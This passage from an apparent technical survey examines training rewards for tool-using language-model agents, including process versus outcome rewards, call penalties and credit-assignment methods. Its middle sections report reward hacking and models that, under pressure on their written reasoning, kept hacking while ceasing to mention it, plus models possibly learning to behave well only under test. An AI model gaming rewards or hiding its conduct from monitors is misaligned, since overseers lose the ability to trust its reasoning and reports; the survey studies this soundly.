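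The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though. Before each action, the agents trained on the posterior also wrote down which answers they still considered possible, and this alone raised the untrained models' accuracy by 3.8 points on average. The teacher also chose some of the actions in these agents' training games.

These written beliefs explain the paper's title. Before training, a model would often write that cups 2 and 4 were both possible and then name one of them. On steps where the evidence was insufficient and the model itself had listed several possible answers, it answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After training with a reward based only on the model's actions, not its written beliefs, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%.

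Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for written beliefs that matched the posterior. For Qwen3-VL-4B, rewarding only the belief left accuracy on HiddenGames about where it started, at 24.6%. On RoboQuest, accuracy fell to 19.7%, from 34.0% for the untrained model when it wrote down its beliefs. When they rewarded both the belief and the action, the agent answered almost every time it had written down a single possibility, even when the evidence still allowed others. Telling the agent to check didn't work well either. When the harness rejected each first answer and told the agent to make sure its evidence was sufficient, the untrained models' accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed by less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks, where the agents mostly repeated their answers.

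The agents learned to persist, but not to explore more skillfully. Each of their steps added about as much evidence as a step by the untrained model. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than the untrained model's, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate. In MineSweeper, where their steps seldom revealed anything useful, they often kept going until they ran out of steps. Across all of HiddenGames, the share of attempts that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19%.

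The method also needs a simulator that can list every possible answer and rule out those that contradict the evidence. That is possible for cups and many puzzles, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for an open-ended research question or a bug in a large program. A developer would have to estimate it with a model that makes mistakes.

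## The case for measuring the process without rewarding it

A developer who can't compute a trustworthy reward for each step can still record the steps and read them. Supporters of this approach would use step counts and records of checking for evaluation, debugging and monitoring, but keep them out of the reward. They argue that a metric is more informative when the agent hasn't been rewarded for raising or lowering it. Suppose an agent rewarded only for working code reruns its tests after an edit. It probably does so because reruns have helped it produce working code. If the trainer had also added 0.1 to the reward for each rerun, the agent might be rerunning tests only to increase its reward.

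Thaman measured exploit rates this way, using rules that searched the agents' logs but were not part of any reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in command-line tasks. A program can detect when an agent takes one, so the measurement doesn't depend on human readers or judge models, which can both be unreliable. The traps would probably lose their value if developers trained against them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a model trained on such traps might learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them.

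### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how this happens in training. Early on, a high score usually goes with good work. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward unusual outputs, where the score depends more on superficial features than on quality.

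Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under the proxy used in training. The pair of rewards is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

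In other words, the proxy ranks at least one worse policy above a better one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, because the proxy then never ranks a house with fewer clean rooms above one with more.

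This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic, 60% of the time. The true rewards are 1.5 and 0.6, but the two-room proxy leaves out the kitchen and gives 0.5 and 0.6, so it scores the second policy higher even though that policy cleans less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the set of policies allows small changes to action probabilities in every direction, two such sums must either rank all the policies identically or disagree about some pair, unless one of them gives every policy the same total. The result holds even among policies close to the best possible. But for a finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that neither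 copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike.

Suppose a correct answer from a search agent is worth 1 to the user and each search takes away 0.01 of that value, but the trainer sets a penalty of 0.05 per search. The agent is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after three searches. The three searches raise the average value to the user from 0.80 to 0.87 but lower the average training reward from 0.80 to 0.75. A penalty of exactly 0.01 would remove this conflict. With no penalty, the two would still conflict, because a reward for correct answers alone would favour twenty more searches that raised accuracy from 90% to 91%, although those searches would take away 0.20 of value.

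The theorem applies to outcome rewards as well as process metrics, so it gives no special reason to distrust process metrics. It does support keeping some measurements out of training. If almost any reward can favour a worse policy, a developer needs evidence other than the reward to judge the trained agent. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

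The paper acknowledges the theorem's limits. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but training may never encounter it. It also assumes a finite environment and a very flexible set of policies. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust its behaviour independently in every situation, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

*Correlated Proxies (2024)* defines reward hacking relative to the starting policy, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* explains, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy did. Suppose the charge of 0.05 trains the search agent to guess. If the agent began with three searches, its true reward falls from 0.87 to 0.80. If it began with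 fifteen searches and the same 90% accuracy, its true reward rises from 0.75 to 0.80, so even an excessive charge can improve an agent that is wasteful enough.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Evidence that training can spoil a useful measurement comes from models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before acting or answering. Developers monitor this text for signs of cheating, which can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

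*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

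If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who tracked only the hacking terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which could have come from ordinary training on an imperfect checker.

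Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that direct pressure on a model's reasoning can make that reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* when they warn developers about training that rewards shorter reasoning or reasoning in a certain style.

Weaker pressure may do little harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that grading models saw the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the released models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but argues that the tests could have missed a rare effect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's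 trajectories. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, it would have lost reward for doing so in 15 of every million trajectories overall. Training might still have taught it to stop mentioning the desire, without changing OpenAI's overall monitoring score.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, exposing the model's reasoning to a grader. In that case too, the grader didn't necessarily penalise the reasoning. Google's run did penalise the behaviour that monitors look for, which is probably why its effect was much easier to see.

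### How far this applies to tool calls

A model can take a shortcut without writing about it, but it can't receive search results without making a search. If a penalty reduces an agent's searches from four to two, the search provider bills for two. When the goal is to control cost, the number of calls is close to what the developer cares about, so Goodhart's law is less of a threat. The agent can still move work to where the penalty doesn't apply, for example by putting fifty web requests into one script that counts as a single call.

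Penalizing steps during training makes the step count less useful as a sign of trouble. An unusually long attempt often means that the agent is stuck, but if steps are penalized, a stuck agent may give up sooner, and its short failures then look like efficient work.

Records of checking are easier to fake, because the log shows what the agent did but not why. An agent can run a test that would pass whatever the code did, or look up a fact that it already has. A program that counts checks would credit both, since both are real tool calls. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues more generally that doubts about whether reasoning is faithful apply to any partial view of an agent, including a subset of its actions. Li and colleagues' reward for certainty had this problem, since useless calls made the model more certain after training than before.

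The case for leaving a metric out of the reward is therefore stronger for checks and exploration than for calls and time. Tokens are harder to place because they cost money, but penalising all of them also penalises written reasoning, as Cursor's penalty does by counting thinking tokens. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps. A penalty per call avoids that direct pressure, although Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can also change how it reasons.

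Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning itself. They think it might make models reason more safely, and that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

### Controlling cost without changing the reward

Recording waste doesn't reduce it. The agent that called a translation tool twice on nearly every input would have kept doing so however carefully its developers tracked the calls. Someone has to control what the calls cost, but penalizing them in the reward is only one way to do that.

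The simplest alternative is a hard limit on calls, like the one in *Search-R1*. The harness blocks any call beyond the limit, so the agent can't exceed it even if it misjudges a task's difficulty. A limit also restricts the policies available to the agent, which is one of the remedies Skalse and colleagues suggest for reward hacking. A developer can change the limit without retraining, as Pu and colleagues did when they doubled their agent's turn limit for testing.

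A limit that applies during training affects what the agent learns. With a limit of ten calls, the agent receives no penalty for using all ten, but it may lose the whole reward for its answer if it needs an eleventh. It therefore learns to finish within ten calls but has little reason to use only three when three would be enough.

Developers can also state a budget in the prompt and vary it by task. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* tested whether agents stay within such budgets, using tasks with a fixed spending limit and tools with different prices. Agents often overspent, and cost feedback in the prompt did not reliably prevent this, so the harness must enforce any strict budget.

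Telling the agent about an enforced limit can still be useful, because an agent that knows it has two calls left can save one for checking its answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling (2025)* found that agents made better use of additional calls when they knew their budget. The study covered only limits on calls. It left open how to combine them with limits on tokens and time, and how an agent should divide its budget across a task.

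A third option is to choose among checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. On a test of 500 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Two checkpoints that score 80% and 81% are therefore hard to tell apart by accuracy, and a developer loses little accuracy by choosing the one that makes fewer calls. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might return to an earlier checkpoint if a model's written reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training.

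Choosing a checkpoint by a metric also optimises that metric, but far more weakly than training on it does. A choice among 20 checkpoints carries at most about 4.3 bits of information, while a reward can influence the update from every trajectory. The optimisation accumulates if developers use the same metric to choose settings for one run after another. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may favour models whose hacking is harder to observe. A developer who selects checkpoints by one metric should evaluate the chosen model with others.

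Going back to an earlier checkpoint can also sacrifice performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* tested a rule that stops training before further optimization of a proxy could reduce the true reward. The rule prevented that harm in every experiment but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is deliberately pessimistic because it must be safe without knowing the true reward. A developer who can measure each checkpoint's accuracy directly can be less cautious.

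Selecting a checkpoint also can't add behaviour that training didn't produce. If every accurate checkpoint calls the translator on nearly every input, the developer can't select one that is both accurate and efficient.

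## Does the final outcome tell the agent enough?

An attempt at one household task in ALFWorld can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, but an outcome reward scores the whole attempt with a single number. GRPO then gives useful and wasted steps the same credit, and it gets no learning signal when the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, argues that the problem gets worse as trajectories grow from single answers to long interactions with tools.

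The misplaced credit averages out over enough attempts. A useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training eventually makes the agent more likely to take it. The disagreement is about how many attempts that takes. Suppose an agent can take either of two actions at some step, and one leads to success 60% of the time and the other 40%. It takes about 50 attempts with each action to separate their success rates by two standard errors. A single step usually matters less in a long task. If the success rates are 51% and 49%, it takes about 5,000 attempts with each.

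*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from step-by-step feedback, up to a polynomial factor in the length of the task, if the data covers the possible behavior well enough. The paper infers that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But the polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the length, a 50-step task could need 2,500 times as much data, which few training budgets would cover.

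### The step values inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO already gives different steps different credit. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Four of the attempts begin with exactly the same text, in which the agent opens an error log, and three of those four succeed. Training pushes the shared text up three times and down once, for an average of +0.5. A trainer who set out to score the opening by the success rate of the attempts that contain it would get the same number, (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5. For any set $\lambda$ of attempts with the same beginning,

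$$\frac{1}{|\lambda|}\sum_{i\in\lambda}\hat A_i = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i\in\lambda}(R_i)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of a step whose reward is the average outcome of all attempts that pass through it. Each time the attempts branch, each smaller group that still shares text gets its own estimate for that text. Once an attempt no longer shares text with any other, the reward for its remaining tokens is just its own outcome.

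The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, whereas the original GRPO first averages within each attempt. It also assumes one update per batch, so clipping never applies. Pu and colleagues' outcome-only method meets both conditions. The proof also requires the beginnings of the attempts to match token for token, which is harder to satisfy.

When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six solutions, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained solutions with a shared beginning. With groups of 36, all 1,100 did. But a group can count even if only two of its solutions share just a few opening words. The proportion of tokens in shared beginnings is more informative, and it rose sharply only as the model's accuracy levelled off. The solutions were also at most 4,096 tokens long and used no tools.

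Long agent trajectories will meet the condition much less often. If two attempts choose the same next token 99% of the time, they stay identical for about 100 tokens on average, or 0.5% of a 20,000-token attempt. After the first difference, their full token histories can't match again, even if both agents open the same files in the same order. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured a looser kind of match during agent training, counting steps that had the same current state and recent history. Even these were scarce, and the matching groups were small. GRPO does assign values to steps, but on a long task those values mostly concern the start of an attempt.

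In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, GRPO makes the start of the best attempt less likely. Six attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the attempt that earned 1 has the same opening as the two that earned 0. The opening's average is 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so it gets an advantage of −0.22. Three attempts contain the opening, which triples the effect. Sullivan and Koller's modified version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. In two settings, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 48.4% to 55.8% and from 53.9% to 57.4%. A smaller model improved in one setting and got slightly worse in the other.

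### Comparing actions from the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or the same room, whatever they wrote on the way there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these returns to get step-level credit. Their method, GiGPO, samples a group of attempts at one task and looks for environment states that occur more than once, within an attempt or across attempts. For each action taken from such a state, it computes the discounted return

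$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The step advantage $A^S$ is this return minus the average for all actions taken from the same state, with or without division by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt, $A^E$, so the total is $A^E + \omega A^S$. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

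In their illustration, two agents see the same page of search results in an online shop. One clicks the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back, then clicks and buys the first item, which is correct. The other moves to the next page of results and eventually fails. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the correct click, the returns are 0.95 for clicking the first item, 0.86 for clicking the second and 0 for moving to the next page. The step advantages, not divided by the standard deviation, are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60.

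The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered from it. Only the discount makes that advantage smaller than the right click's. GiGPO therefore mildly penalizes delay, although the GiGPO paper presents it as a credit-assignment method.

Feng and colleagues trained GRPO and GiGPO with the same settings and eight attempts per task. Fang, Lin and colleagues later reran both methods alongside their own, ProxMO, in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026). The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. For Feng and colleagues' GiGPO results, it uses the version that divides by the standard deviation.

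| Model and test | Feng and colleagues: GRPO | GiGPO | Fang and colleagues: GRPO | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

The gain is therefore reproducible, at least on these two benchmarks. The extra computation took about half a second in a training iteration of roughly six minutes. Removing either of the two advantages lowered success considerably.

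But both benchmarks suit the method. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because untrained agents repeat themselves and try impossible actions. A research agent that words every query differently may rarely see the same page twice. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a step gets no step-level signal if its state is unique in the batch or if all the matching steps have the same return. GiGPO then falls back to GRPO.

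Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, compares each step with steps from other attempts at the same task, giving more weight to states described in similar words, so it doesn't need exact matches. It also increases the effect of rare successes on training and reduces the effect of rare failures. With the published settings, however, this raises the advantage of a success by less than 1% when 25% of attempts succeed, so most of ProxMO's gain probably comes from comparing similar states.

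Comparing actions from matching states can still be misleading. Two agents may reach the same page of results after one has ruled out the first item, so the same click may not be equally useful to both. He and colleagues found that such mismatches noticeably biased GiGPO's step advantages, although GRPO's advantages were much further off. Their method gives more weight to comparisons in which the recent histories also match.

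Small samples are another problem, because an action followed by a lucky success can dominate a small group of matching steps, just as a lone success can dominate a small group of whole attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that such actions can make training oscillate in its later stages, and they shrink estimates based on few samples. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the mix of whole-attempt and step-level credit from step to step, according to how improbable the model's response was.

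### Learning step rewards from ranked attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second model to score the steps, so that no state has to recur. Their method, iStar, pairs better and worse attempts by outcome and trains the second model $\pi_\phi$ on the pairs with a DPO loss. The reference policy is the latest copy of the agent, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward for an action $a_t$, given the task $x$ and the observations so far $o_{1:t}$, is

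$$r_\phi(o_{1:t},a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}.$$

An action gets a positive reward if the second model assigns it a higher probability than the agent did. The DPO loss compares only the sums of these rewards over whole attempts. If two attempts begin with the same action and then diverge, that action's reward cancels out, so the difference must come from the later steps. If they share no actions, the pair doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the steps, and only many pairs together can narrow it down. The trainer normalizes the step rewards within the group and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

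On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with iStar succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO and 77.4% for RLOO, the outcome-only method that iStar was added to. iStar's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes can't be undone, iStar reached 91.7%, GiGPO 85.9% and RLOO 86.3%. Such scores aren't comparable between papers. On WebShop, Liu and colleagues' GRPO baseline got 80.1%, while Feng and colleagues' got 66.1% with a model of the same size.

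In single-run tests, results depended on how the step rewards were used in training. On WebShop, adding them to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, while computing separate advantages for the two gave 89.1%. On VisualSokoban, the game's built-in step penalties raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar reached 93.0%. Attempts also became shorter under iStar, even though it doesn't explicitly penalize steps.

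Because iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, it also works on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which GPT-4o judges how well the agent achieved its social goals. In the hard scenarios, a Llama model's average score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are improvements of about 2% and 7%, although Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%.

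### Averaging over repeated rollouts

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduces AgentPRM, which estimates the value of each action directly. AgentPRM runs the current agent several times on each task and averages the discounted returns of all the attempts in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. It then trains a process reward model to predict these averages, so that the model can also score actions that no attempt included. In the last stage, the agent proposes different responses at recorded states, the process reward model ranks them, and the agent learns from the rankings through an online form of DPO. This stage doesn't run the environment, which helps when tools are slow.

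Choudhury repeated the cycle three times with a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The paper gives 10,000 attempts per cycle in one place and 70,000 in another. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%, while the average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7. Choudhury did not compare this agent with one trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, so the results show that the method works but not that the step values were necessary.

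The learned values also became unreliable as the agent changed. In one run with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the process reward kept rising. Retraining the reward model on fresh attempts each cycle reduces this problem.

The agent needed to explore as well as receive better credit for its steps, because a step score can't favor a good action that the agent never tries. In the first cycle, Choudhury kept the same reward model but took half the practice states from a stronger agent's attempts, and success reached 82% instead of 73.9%. Prompting the agent to try different strategies during training raised it to 84%.

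### Rewarding progress

This kind of process reward model predicts the agent's chance of success after a step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the reward for a step should instead be the change in that chance. If an agent starts a debugging task with a 30% chance of success, the reward for its first step would be the amount by which that step raises or lowers the 30%.

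| Step | Chance of success afterward | Reward for the state reached | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the failing test | 70% | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Makes a confusing edit | 65% | 0.65 | −0.05 |

If each step's reward is the chance of success after it, the harmful edit gets almost as much as the step that found the problem, because that earlier step had already raised the chance. Ten idle steps at 65% would add 6.5 points, while solving the task adds only 1. Progress rewards are instead the change in that chance at each step, so idle steps add nothing and the total is the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps the agent takes. With an initial chance of 30%, the total once the outcome is known is +0.70 for a success and −0.30 for a failure.

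Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model in training according to a strong model's estimated chance of success from the state reached. The model in training learned only to rephrase the question and solved nothing. Rewarding the gain in the chance of success rather than its absolute level makes no difference when a trainer compares actions from the same state, since they all start from the same chance. AgentPRM compares actions this way, and Choudhury got similar results whether he trained the reward model on absolute values or on relative ones.

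If progress is measured by the agent's own chance of success, the progress reward leads to exactly the same expected update as the outcome reward, because a policy gradient already credits each action with its effect on the outcome. PPO's value model is also trained to estimate this chance of success. Step values based on the agent's own success rate therefore add no information about what leads to success. They can only reduce noise, so the agent can learn the same thing from fewer attempts. This supports the conclusion of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the weakness lies in the algorithms.

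To add information beyond the final outcome, Setlur and colleagues measure progress by the success rate of a different policy, called a prover. The prover can't be too weak or too strong, because it would then fail or succeed whatever step the agent took. One option is a prover that gives the agent $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the agent's chance of success on one attempt is $Q$, the prover's is $1-(1-Q)^K$. With four attempts, a step that raises the agent's chance from 10% to 20% raises the prover's from 34% to 59%, which makes the progress easier to detect. With 32 attempts, the same step raises the prover's chance only from 97% to nearly 100%.

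On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with these progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome-only training for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the gain doesn't come simply from copying a stronger model.

Progress is harder to measure when an agent uses tools. A trainer can restart a mathematical solution from any line, but restarting an agent halfway means restoring its files, web pages and databases. The chance of success can also rise through luck, such as when a vague query happens to return the right document. *AgentPRM* (2025), a separate method with the same name as Choudhury's, scores each of an agent's steps by both chance of success and progress.

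### When step signals add information

Step signals seem to help more on longer tasks. In Feng and colleagues' tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 points on household tasks with one object to find and place, and by 23 points on tasks with two. However, GRPO scored much lower on the two-object tasks, so there was more room for improvement. Step rewards also helped most on the longest tasks in an experiment with video-editing agents.

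The outcome is also less informative about individual steps when an attempt can succeed despite bad ones. If any wrong step ruins the result, as in a chain of algebra, a correct answer implies that nearly every step was sound. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise for models that judge whether a piece of reasoning succeeds. Rewarding such a model only for predicting the outcome teaches it about the steps when the outcome depends closely on them, but much less when it doesn't. In tool use, the outcome often depends only loosely on individual steps, because an agent can click the wrong item, go back and still succeed.

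The agent's success rate limits all of these methods. If every attempt fails, GiGPO compares zeros, AgentPRM's values are all zero, and iStar has no success to pair with a failure, although its reward model can still apply what it learned on other tasks. Other information is then needed, such as Dupty and colleagues' penalty for repeated observations. If every attempt succeeds, GiGPO's discounted returns distinguish only fast successes from slow ones.

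Between these extremes, a developer can either get more training signal from each attempt or sample more attempts. Pu and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per task. Feng and colleagues gave both GRPO and GiGPO eight attempts, so their comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would have matched GiGPO if given 32. Sampling more is simpler when attempts take little time and computing, but step signals become more valuable when each attempt occupies a browser or a test server for an hour.

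## Does charging for calls make agents skip work they need?

When every attempt at a task fails, an outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. An additive charge for tool calls still produces an update, and the update teaches the agent to give up sooner. Suppose attempt $i$ makes $m_i$ calls and the trainer subtracts $c$ for each call, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the whole group fails, attempt $i$ earns $-c\,m_i$, and its advantage is

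$$\hat A_i = \frac{-c\,m_i + c\,\operatorname{mean}(m)}{c\,\operatorname{std}(m)} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(m) - m_i}{\operatorname{std}(m)}.$$

When every attempt in a group fails, normalizing rewards within the group cancels out the size of the charge. Four failures with 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the charge per call is 0.1 or 0.001. The attempt that gave up after one call is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer in a group where half the attempts succeed, which gets an advantage of +1. Under a gated charge, all four failures get a reward of 0, so the group produces no update.

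When an agent solves a task 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At a 2% success rate, the share rises to 85%. In those groups, an additive penalty on calls only trains the agent to make fewer calls, which makes success even rarer if the task needs several.

PPO doesn't normalize within a group, so a smaller penalty does push the agent less strongly, but still toward fewer calls. Once failure is nearly certain, the agent can improve its reward only by avoiding the penalty for further calls, which it can do by stopping. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw when they added OTC-PO's two reward terms instead of multiplying them. The agent made fewer calls but produced no correct answers.

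A trainer can also penalize calls by accident. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a model to score each call from 0 to 1 for whether it was necessary and well made. No score was negative, but normalization across a GRPO group made below-average scores negative, which biased the agent toward fewer calls. They fixed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. With that change and a weight of 0.01 on the call scores, a 7-billion-parameter search agent averaged 48.6% on seven question sets, compared with 46.9% for the outcome reward alone.

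### Why a gate is not enough

Agents trained with gated rewards have also stopped calling tools. One reason is that when every attempt succeeds, GRPO scales even a tiny charge for calls up to full strength. As Fang and Sun point out in *AdaTIR* (2026), correct attempts then get negative advantages just because they used more calls than average.

This can do harm when the extra calls are useful, because attempts that skip them can still succeed by luck. Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 98%, and four of eight attempts make it. All eight succeed about 60% of the time, and a gated charge of any size then gives the four attempts with the call an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. Over all possible outcomes, the attempts with the call average about −0.5. GRPO would therefore train the agent to stop making a call that prevents four errors in five. *FrogNano* avoids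 this by discarding groups with uniform outcomes before applying the penalty.

Another reason is that OTC-PO's target number of calls changes during training, and a single lucky guess can set it to zero. Once no attempt in a group makes a call, the collapse in calls is hard to reverse by training on the agent's own attempts.

### A fixed budget and a charge for missing evidence

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO, published in November 2026, to keep penalties on calls from making agents skip work they need. Of their 221 GAIA attempts, 82.8% had contained calls that could have been removed, but missed evidence did more harm than wasted calls. Attempts with an unused clue ended in a wrong answer 74% of the time, compared with 42% for attempts with calls that returned nothing new.

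Before training, a judge model takes a successful attempt at each task from an existing dataset, reduces it to its essential steps, and lists the evidence those steps depend on. A second prompt checks that an agent could realistically complete the task in that number of steps, which then becomes the task's budget $B$. The budget stays fixed during training, so a lucky guess can't lower it. For the 300 training tasks, the budgets were 3 to 5 calls, compared with 7 to 12 in the original attempts.

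The reward is

$$R = \left[s + (1-s)\,b\,E\right]\left[1 + 0.5\tanh\left(\gamma(1-u)\right)\right], \qquad u = \frac{m+d}{B} + (1-E).$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, $m$ is the number of calls, and $d$ is the number of calls that exactly repeat an earlier one. A wrong answer earns partial credit of up to $b$ for evidence. The second bracket raises or lowers the reward by at most half, depending on the cost $u$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward changes with $u$. Since $b$ is at most 0.30, a wrong answer always earns less than 0.45, while a correct one earns more than 0.5.

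The term $1-E$ penalizes the agent for evidence it never gathered. A correct guess made without any calls is penalized as much as a correct answer given after using the whole budget to find all the evidence, so both earn 1. With a budget of 4 and $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer given after finding all the evidence in three calls earns 1.12. Under OTC-PO's PPO formula, an agent that was right 80% of the time from memory and 90% after one search earned more by guessing. Under CARE-PO it would earn 0.80 on average by guessing and at least 1.01 by searching, even if the search took three calls.

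The advantages also change in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose that, of the four failures with 1, 2, 3 and 4 calls, the first two found nothing and the last two each found half the evidence. With the same budget and $\gamma$, their advantages are −1.00, −1.00, +1.13 and +0.86, so training favors the two attempts that kept searching.

If none of the eight attempts in a group finds any evidence, all the rewards are 0 again. CARE-PO therefore adds the original successful attempt to every group. When all eight attempts fail and find no evidence, the added attempt gets an advantage of +2.83 and each failure gets −0.35. In most groups, the added attempt is wasteful enough to score below average, and the trainer then sets its advantage to zero.

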